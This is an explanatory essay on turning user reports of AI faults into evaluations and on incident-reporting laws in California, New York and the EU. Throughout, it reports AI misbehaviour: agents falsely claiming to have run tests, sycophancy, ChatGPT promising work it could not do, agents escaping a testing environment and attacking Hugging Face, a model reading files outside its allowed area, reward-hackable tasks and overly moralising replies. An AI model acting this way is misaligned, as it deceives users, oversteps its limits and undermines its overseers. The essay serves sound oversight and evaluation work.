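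Researchers now test for several kinds of sycophancy, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a doubtful account of a quarrel.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how a company can use reports while keeping them valid as tests. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was also more common when people argued back. Anthropic trained the new model on artificial conversations with the same patterns. It then tested the model by having it continue real conversations that people had sent in through the feedback button,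 in which earlier models had been sycophantic.

In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. But the comparison may favour the newer model if the test included some conversations because Opus 4.6 had failed in them. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in tests of Astra's resistance to attack, which used prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

### From 40 reports to 200 scenarios

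Suppose 40 people report in one month that a coding agent claimed to have run a project's tests when it had not. The company is about to release a new version and wants to know whether the fault will get worse.

Its engineers should sort the reports by the harm they describe, because sorting by the number or anger of the complaints will put irritating habits ahead of dangerous ones. OpenAI uses a scale from 0 to 4 for its agents, on which 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI usually gives false claims of success a lower score. But such a claim could be serious if it led a user to install an untested change to a hospital's software, so the engineers also need to know what each user did after believing the agent.

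The engineers then try to reproduce each case several times, using the harness and settings from the report, because the setup can change the result. Kirgis and colleagues found differences between ChatGPT's website and the API, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a similar difference for sycophancy. In this example the engineers reproduce 12 of the 40 cases. They shouldn't dismiss the other 28, because the users' logs may already prove that the agent's claims were false.

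Next they look for the smallest case that still fails. They remove files, instructions and earlier messages one at a time, and rerun the task several times after each removal. They might find, for example, that the agent usually makes the false claim after the tests fail to start. But removing too much can remove the real cause. If the fault appears only after three hours of work, a two-message version may fail for some unrelated reason.

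Once the engineers have narrowed down the cause, they write 200 new scenarios, varying the programming language, the size of the project, the length of the session and the reason the tests won't start. A company that tests only the wording in the reports may fix the problem only for that wording. *SyPS* (2026) found that sycophancy depends on social cues such as confidence or distress, and warns that a test with one neutral prompt may underestimate the risk in real use. The engineers also need some scenarios in which the tests run normally, because otherwise an agent that always says "I could not run the tests" would get a perfect score. When Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5 less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, it found a similar problem, a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which were too discouraging or moralising.

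The 200 scenarios must stay out of the training data, or a good score may show only that the model has learned the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that, except where marked, its alignment tests share no prompts or detailed scenarios with training. Some of those tests continue real sessions in which an agent had behaved destructively. Training on similar tasks is still useful. For GPT-5, OpenAI created coding tasks that the model could not finish and rewarded it for admitting this. In OpenAI's coding deception test, GPT-5 was then deceptive 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3.

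Somebody also has to decide which answers count as failures. An automatic judge that wrongly flagged one honest answer in 50 would report about four failures in 200 answers from an agent that never lied. A person should therefore read every flagged answer without knowing which version wrote it. Judges can also be biased, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

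The engineers also need a random sample of real sessions to estimate how often the fault occurs in ordinary work. A program can search the sample for sessions where the agent claims in its final message that the tests passed, but the log contains no test run. It will miss subtler falsehoods, such as when the agent claims to have run all the tests but ran only half.

The company should write down what would delay the release before anyone sees the results, because people can easily find a reason to accept a bad score once a launch date is near. It should then run the test on every new version of the model or harness, and add harder scenarios as models improve. Anthropic learned this from training tasks that let its models use a computer. It had checked some of them only with older, weaker models, and about half turned out to reward cheating or make it possible.

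Finally, the company should tell the 40 people what it found and ask them to try the fix. They may find cases it missed, although people who hear that a fault is fixed may stop looking for it. The company can describe the fault publicly, but should keep some scenarios private so that they don't end up in a later model's training data.

### Four failures against twelve

Both versions of the agent attempt the 200 scenarios. The old one falsely claims to have run the tests in 4 of them (2%), and the new one in 12 (6%).

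The usual formula gives about a 4% chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions were equally honest. This is just under the customary 5% limit. An exact calculation, which suits such small counts better, gives 7%. So if the company's rule was to delay the release when the result is significant at 5%, the decision depends on which calculation the rule specified. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to nearly eight percentage points.

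Because both versions attempted the same scenarios, the engineers can learn more by checking which ones each version failed. If the new version failed the same four as the old one plus eight others, all eight changes were for the worse, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. If the two versions failed entirely different scenarios, 12 changes were for the worse and four for the better, which would happen by luck about 8% of the time.

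The test was also too small. Even if the true rates are 2% and 6%, a test with 200 scenarios would produce a significant result only about half the time. By the formula used earlier for pass rates, the company needs about 370 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The company should hold the release for a few days and run both versions on 400 new scenarios. If the gap remains, it should not release the new version as it is. If that version is much better in other ways, the company could add a check to the harness that compares the agent's final message with its log and warns the user when the agent claims to have run tests but the log shows no such run. This wouldn't make the model more honest, but the user would know not to rely on the claim. If the gap disappears, the company can release the new version and keep all 600 scenarios for next time.

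During those few days it should also replay ordinary sessions, because tests built from past failures can be a poor guide to what will happen after release. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. In the 13 cases where the rate later changed by half or more, tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before predicted the right direction in seven, about what chance would give. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it in 12. This is a small sample, and none of the cases involved deception, but the result suggests that 2% and 6% shouldn't be read as forecasts.

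Replaying sessions takes a much larger sample. If the old version makes a false claim in one of every 2,000 ordinary sessions and the new version does so in three of every 2,000, the company needs about 16,000 sessions per version to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is feasible for a large developer. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of its predecessor's. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of attempts, and its predecessor's did in 2.8%, but excluding those attempts for both models made little difference to the result.

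### How much a worry without numbers should count

The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no test result to support them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises OpenAI for releasing the model "despite recognized issues". That is a little unfair, because the testers had recognised that something was wrong but had not identified it as sycophancy. OpenAI itself says the launch was the wrong decision.

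Lambert says AI companies tend to make this mistake because their researchers are good at raising scores and, with hundreds of measurements, can easily come to believe that nothing important is missing. He quotes the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." But people remember the times when the anecdotes were right, and OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Lambert admits that models that feel odd are common, and wonders whether the flattering GPT-4o might have been a better assistant for most purposes.

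False alarms do harm because every delay keeps improvements from users, sometimes including safety fixes. Suppose releasing a seriously faulty model would hurt a company 20 times as much as a week's delay. If a week of investigation would always find the fault, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious fault is above one in 20. If the investigation would find only half of such faults, the chance needs to be above one in ten. If testers objected to every release and were right once in 30 times, delaying whenever they objected would do the company more harm than good. A company can find out how reliable its testers' objections are by recording each one before launch and checking later whether it was right.

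A worry that nobody has measured should usually delay a release for a short investigation, but not block it indefinitely. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the replies that bothered them, shown these to other people alongside the old model's replies without saying which was which, and written a rough test for any problem this revealed. That might have taken a few days, about as long as the flattering version was in use. A slower rollout would not have been enough, because the users in the A/B test liked the model. When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the company should wait until it can explain the worry.

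### When AI reads the conversations

Companies found it hard to use this kind of evidence even before they had hundreds of millions of chatbot users. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Wesley Deng and colleagues interviewed people in industry who already involved users in checking AI systems. The interviewees had trouble recruiting suitable users, rewarding them properly, guiding their work and turning their reports into something a team could act on. They also met obstacles within their organisations. Feedback buttons have since made it much easier to find users, but someone still has to read the reports.

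AI models can now do much of that reading and look for faults that nobody reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had caused this. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do such work, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight messages in a row by offering to do something instead of doing it, which few people would report but which could annoy many.

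The models' findings matched known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, including the lower warmth that users complained about in GPT-5. This is reassuring, but finding the differences before users did would have been stronger evidence for the method. Newer models were also better judges than older ones, so the method should improve as models do.

Its weakness is that a worsening mood is not a reliable sign of sycophancy, which people often enjoy. The complaint may instead come from a relative, or from a user who later compares experiences with other people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users detect sycophancy by asking different chatbots the same question and by looking for inconsistent answers. A judge that reads only one conversation can't use either method.

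A judge can also assess only what the conversation contains. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data, but the macro deleted whole rows. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect if the user had not come back and reported it. If the user had restored a backup without telling ChatGPT, the conversation would have looked like a success.

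Replaying old conversations with a new model has different limits. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many decisions. But the company says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly moved. The replays were more useful for the rates that did change, which are the ones a company most needs to know about before a launch.

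Anthropic's experience in 2026 also suggests that no company should rely on its own monitoring alone. According to its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, outside evaluators, not the company's internal tests, caught recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside the area it was supposed to stay in.

Outsiders rarely have access to real conversations because they are private. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. 63.9% of the time, the results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in actual use, compared with 50% for guessing. A more recent collection that included work with agents might predict this better, and users could help build one by donating their transcripts.

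## Who must respond: laws, duties and independent bodies

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI had to listen because Hugging Face is a well-known company and was the victim of the attack. A user with a worrying transcript can send it in, but usually nobody has to read it, investigate it or reply.

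### Developer, customer or outside body

Users could send their reports to the developer, to a large customer such as their employer, or to an outside body such as a regulator or a university.

| Who receives reports | Access to data | Power to fix the fault | Reason to ignore bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Logs, settings, dates of changes and total use | Nearly complete | A confirmed fault can cost it sales, a release date or a lawsuit |
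| A large customer | Its own staff's sessions | Can change its own setup, press the developer or leave | Its managers chose the product |
| An outside body | What users send and the developer agrees to share | None, unless a law provides it | Little, unless it depends on the industry for money |

A developer can have the data and still not notice what is in it. California alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. A customer has less data but can act quickly on what it learns. Dai and colleagues give the example of an AI note-taker that makes mistakes about medicines patients take on a schedule. If clinicians report these mistakes, their hospital can warn everyone to check those lines, even if the supplier never fixes the fault.

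Outside bodies have the least reason to hide a model's faults, but they also have the most trouble finding them. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. If that is true, a small charity would have little chance of getting the same logs. Outside bodies can also be short of money. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) point out that the US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic raised 400 times as much from Amazon alone.

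Users should therefore send reports to the developer, because only the developer can repair most faults, and send a copy to a body that doesn't sell the product. It is harder to decide what the developer should then owe the sender. American banks and airlines have worked under two different sets of rules on this for years.

### Banks that have to reply

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began taking customers' complaints in 2011 and forwards them to the companies concerned. A company should normally answer within 15 days, or within 60 if the case is complicated, and the customer can comment on the answer. The bureau also publishes complaints in a database, without customers' names, and includes a customer's description of the problem only if the customer agrees.

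Some people have had refunds they would not otherwise have got, but a duty to reply does not oblige a company to investigate. In 2019 the three big credit-reporting companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, reported giving some relief in nearly 25% of the complaints that the law required them to review. By 2021 the figure was below 2%. The companies suspected that credit-repair firms were sending many of the complaints from templates, and often did not answer these properly. They were probably right about some of them, but people who had a real error on their credit report and had copied a template because it was well written got the same treatment.

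This system would suit complaints that the records of one account can settle, such as that a coding agent deleted a customer's files or that a company charged for usage that never happened. But those records can't show whether a model forgets instructions more often than it did last month, and the company could truthfully reply that it had found nothing unusual in the user's conversation. There is also a good deal of law on what a bank owes its customers, and almost none on how often a model may be wrong.

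Replying to each report individually would also be expensive. If a developer received 100,000 written reports a month and spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 100 full-time staff. If it could sort them into 200 groups and spend a day on each group, it would need ten. So the developer should send each user an immediate receipt, the name of the group containing their report, and later a dated answer about the whole group, covering whether engineers reproduced the fault, what they found and what they changed. When the developer closes a case, it should give a reason and say what new evidence would lead it to reopen the case.

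### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, and that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting such near misses, but pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

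A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a suspension or a fine, provided the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. NASA's analysts can telephone the pilot with questions before removing the pilot's name from the report. They warn the authorities about urgent hazards and publish the lessons in a newsletter and a searchable database. NASA has received more than two million reports. Gailmard and colleagues credit the system with significantly improving aviation's safety culture. But flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades, so nobody can say how many accidents the system prevented.

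Most AI users don't need this protection. Engineers inside AI companies are in a position like the pilots', because they know about mistakes and could lose their jobs for revealing them. California now forbids the largest developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to manage the gravest safety risks and who report serious dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside firms hired to evaluate models get no such protection. In New York, the attorney general has asked AI workers to report unsafe practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

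NASA's newsletter works because a pilot who reads it can fly differently the next day. AI users can act on some lessons, such as keeping backups or starting a fresh session, but they can't repair the model. Publishing lessons would therefore achieve less in AI than in aviation unless the developer also had to respond.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) observes that reporting systems usually aim at either learning or accountability. The aviation system shows why the two are hard to combine when people report their own mistakes, since fear of punishment keeps them quiet. Users who report an AI model's behaviour have few mistakes of their own to admit, so one office could use their reports for both purposes.

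### Which reports a law should require

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems and drew on 21 studies of how well such systems work. They recommend starting with a short list of severe events that developers must report, and letting anyone report lesser harms voluntarily. A long compulsory list would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. They also recommend protecting companies that report promptly and honestly, unless they were wilfully negligent, and revising the list as the technology changes.

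This is a sensible way to treat companies, but nearly everything heavy users notice would fall into the voluntary part. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow list leaves out existing harms such as bias. The voluntary part is useful only if somebody has to read it and can find out how much people use each model.

Universities could read some of the reports from users. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a project set up in 1998 in which academics investigated individual drug reactions. It found harms from cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and ordinary reporting had missed, and prompted changes to the drugs' labels. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US government and Carnegie Mellon University created a centre to coordinate reports of security flaws. The centre normally publishes a flaw 45 days after contacting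 the software's maker, whether or not the maker has fixed it. It cannot order a repair, but the deadline gives companies a good reason to respond.

An AI centre could do the same with groups of reports. It could send the developer the transcripts, ask how many comparable sessions there had been, and publish the pattern and the reply after 45 days. If the developer refused to give the number, the centre could publish the refusal.

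### California's public channel

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued in 2025 for combining reports from developers and users, so that government would know more of what the industry knows. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, gives both groups a way to report. Since the law took effect in January 2026, developers have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report one, through a confidential portal described on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

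The two kinds of report have different legal weight. The California Legislature wrote that the office "shall review" developers' reports and "may review" the public's. The definition of an incident is also very narrow, and covers only these events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.
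- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A regression or a quirk would not count under SB 53. Most deception would not count either, because the law is concerned with models that deceive their developers. It would not cover an agent that forged its user's approval and then deleted the company's database. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide might count as a loss of control, but SB 53 does not define that term. Even the attack on Hugging Face seems to fit only the fourth category, if it fits any. California sued OpenAI under the state's much older unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

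A member of the public who reports an incident may also learn little, because the office doesn't have to reply. But when an employee responsible for these risks uses a large developer's internal channel, the developer must update that person monthly on its investigation. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the incident reports through public records requests, and that companies' trade secrets may be removed even from what legislators see. The office must produce an annual summary without names from 2027. LawAI says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it.

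### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), closely follow California's. The public can report incidents, but the state must review only developers' reports, and the reports are exempt from records requests. The bill that rewrote the act, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same four kinds of incident and puts the new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office has begun registering large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general's new unit will also investigate potential harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).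 Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The most useful difference for users is the deadline. A developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. A good transcript from a user could be enough, which would start the 72 hours before the developer has finished its own inquiry. Users who see what looks like a critical incident should send the evidence to the developer as well as the state, and keep proof of when they sent it.

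The office's annual report, due from 2028, must also include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of these models. The office could therefore publish patterns in reports of problems that do not qualify as critical incidents, but it is not required to.

### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. The definition covers any case, even one with a single victim, in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

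Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most uses that the act lists, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Because the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have no practical effect before those dates.

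Most ordinary chatbots and coding agents are not high-risk systems, but separate rules apply to the models behind them. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents since August 2025 and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in places such as social media and to make it easier for users to report them, but they only have to pass on what they judge to be serious.

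Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the act complain to the national authority, which must take the complaint into account. A user who reports a regression would have to explain which rule it breaks, and usually there is none. A complaint about deception has a better chance, because the act bans AI that uses purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that are likely to cause significant harm. But an agent's false claim to have run tests would probably not fall under this ban, because nobody designed the agent to deceive.

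EU consumer law fits regressions much better. Under Article 19 of a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company that changes a service during a contract must have a valid reason and tell the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must give notice in advance, and the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. It is unclear how courts would apply this to a language model, whose answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, which excludes many of the programmers who complain most.

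| Law | Regression | Deception of a user | Quirk | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Almost never | No | The developer, then the state office |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Only if serious harm or a breach of rights follows | Only if serious harm or a breach of rights follows | Only if serious harm or a breach of rights follows | The provider, then the national authority or AI Office |
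| EU AI Act, complaints | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | The national authority |
| EU consumer law | Possibly | Possibly, if the service is not as described | Rarely | The company that sold the service |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan. Where such duties exist, each requires one organisation to report on what it controls. If one company's model fails inside another company's harness, each company may see only part of the failure, while the user has seen all of it.

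### Notice of model changes

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must include, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions and a way to contact the company. The developer needn't say how the model's behaviour has changed, and each large developer decides what counts as substantial. The rule covers only models, not harnesses, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report any of its three harmful changes to Claude Code in spring 2026.

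Programmers quoted in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) want more than this. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains says developers don't need every internal detail, but should hear what changed, what to expect and how to adapt. Rajesh Jethwa also wants companies to say who was affected and to acknowledge a problem while they are still investigating it, which matters because they can't give advance notice of a bug they don't know about.

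Companies have reasons to keep some changes quiet. A detailed notice could show competitors how to run a model more cheaply, or show attackers which safeguard has just changed. Telling people about an A/B test can distort its results. Some harnesses also change several times a week, and few users would read that many notices.

Most of these objections concern explaining how a change works, while users mainly need to know its effects. A notice such as "From 4 March, Claude Code reasons less by default; here is how to restore the old setting" gives competitors very little information. A company could publish one for every change that it expects users to notice or that lowers a score in its own tests. For experiments and security fixes, it could delay the notice by a few weeks. It should also keep the old version available for a while so that users can run a blind comparison.

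Notices would probably cause some false reports, just as knowing that a phone was on gave some people headaches. A developer could measure this by telling a random half of its users about a harmless change a week before telling the rest. If complaints rose only among those who had been told, the announcement would be the cause. That would be a reason to read complaints carefully, but not a good reason to keep changes secret, since users who don't know about a change also blame the wrong things.

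### Publishing what users send

Gailmard and colleagues favour public data because outsiders make discoveries with it. For example, researchers have searched the Food and Drug Administration's open database of drug reports and found possible interactions that nobody had noticed. A public record would also make it harder for a developer to tell each user that nobody else has complained.

But AI transcripts can reveal more about a person than a list of symptoms does, and removing the name may not hide who wrote them. A report of a failed safeguard can also serve as instructions for defeating it. People may also treat raw counts of published reports as rates, as opponents of vaccines have long done with reports of suspected side effects.

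The practical compromise is to publish different parts of a report at different times. Counts, dates, versions and the developer's reply could appear immediately. A user could agree to release a short description, as bank customers do, and approved researchers could read the full transcripts under a duty of confidentiality. Reports that would help an attacker could wait until the developer had fixed the fault. California's exemption of all reports from records requests is hard to defend for those that contain no dangerous details or trade secrets, though it spares the state from separating them from the rest.

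### Pay and campaigns

Heavy users do useful testing for companies whose products they pay to use. Running a task 20 times to show that a fault is real can use up a subscriber's weekly allowance. It seems fair to pay them, but paying for each confirmed fault encourages people to submit large numbers of unreliable reports, now that AI can write them. With a reward of $500, someone whose reports are right only once in 100 times earns an average of $5 a report, and generating one may cost a few cents. The developer has to read all 100. The curl project stopped paying for security reports when it faced much the same problem.

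Companies could instead refund the usage a reporter spends reproducing a fault, which would give people no reason to invent one. They could also pay a panel of experienced users by the hour, whatever the members find. Panel members might still hesitate to criticise a company that pays them, so an outside body would be a better employer, perhaps funded by a levy on developers.

Organised campaigns are harder to judge. AIDS activists had leverage because trials needed willing patients. An AI company loses little when one subscriber leaves, so users who want influence have to act together. The campaign that brought back GPT-4o was a legitimate use of customers' power.

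If 5,000 people send in the same paragraph, the receiving body learns that 5,000 people want something, but it may have evidence of only one event. It should record the demand, count the paragraph once as evidence, and read any attached transcripts separately. The credit-reporting companies were wrong to treat copied text as a reason to ignore the sender.

### Speaking for everyone else

The users who file detailed reports are largely programmers, and most of the reports discussed here are in English. These users can describe faults in coding agents well, but they can't report what a Swahili-speaking nurse or a teenager who confides in a chatbot experiences. A company that ranks faults by the number of complaints will fix the programmers' problems first.

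Suppose a product has a million users who write in English and 10,000 who write in Swahili. An irritating formatting fault brings 300 reports from the English users, and dangerous medical advice brings 20 from the Swahili users. The formatting fault has 15 times as many reports, but the medical fault has nearly seven times as many per user (2 per 1,000, compared with 0.3). The body that receives the reports can calculate these rates only if it knows how many users write in each language, and only the developer has those numbers.

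Better reporting forms would help a little. California's form asks people to explain why an incident qualifies under the law, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just been harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that there has been little work on supporting members of the public who lack technical knowledge. A model can translate reports from almost any language, provided the original is kept so that a person can check the translation.

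But a better form won't reach people who have never heard of the system. The receiving body would have to recruit some of its paid panel from groups that seldom complain, and ask them what they have noticed before showing them a list of known faults. It would also need a separate route for people a model can affect even though they don't use it, such as job applicants. They have no transcript to send, but they can name the employer, and the outside body could then ask the employer for the missing details.
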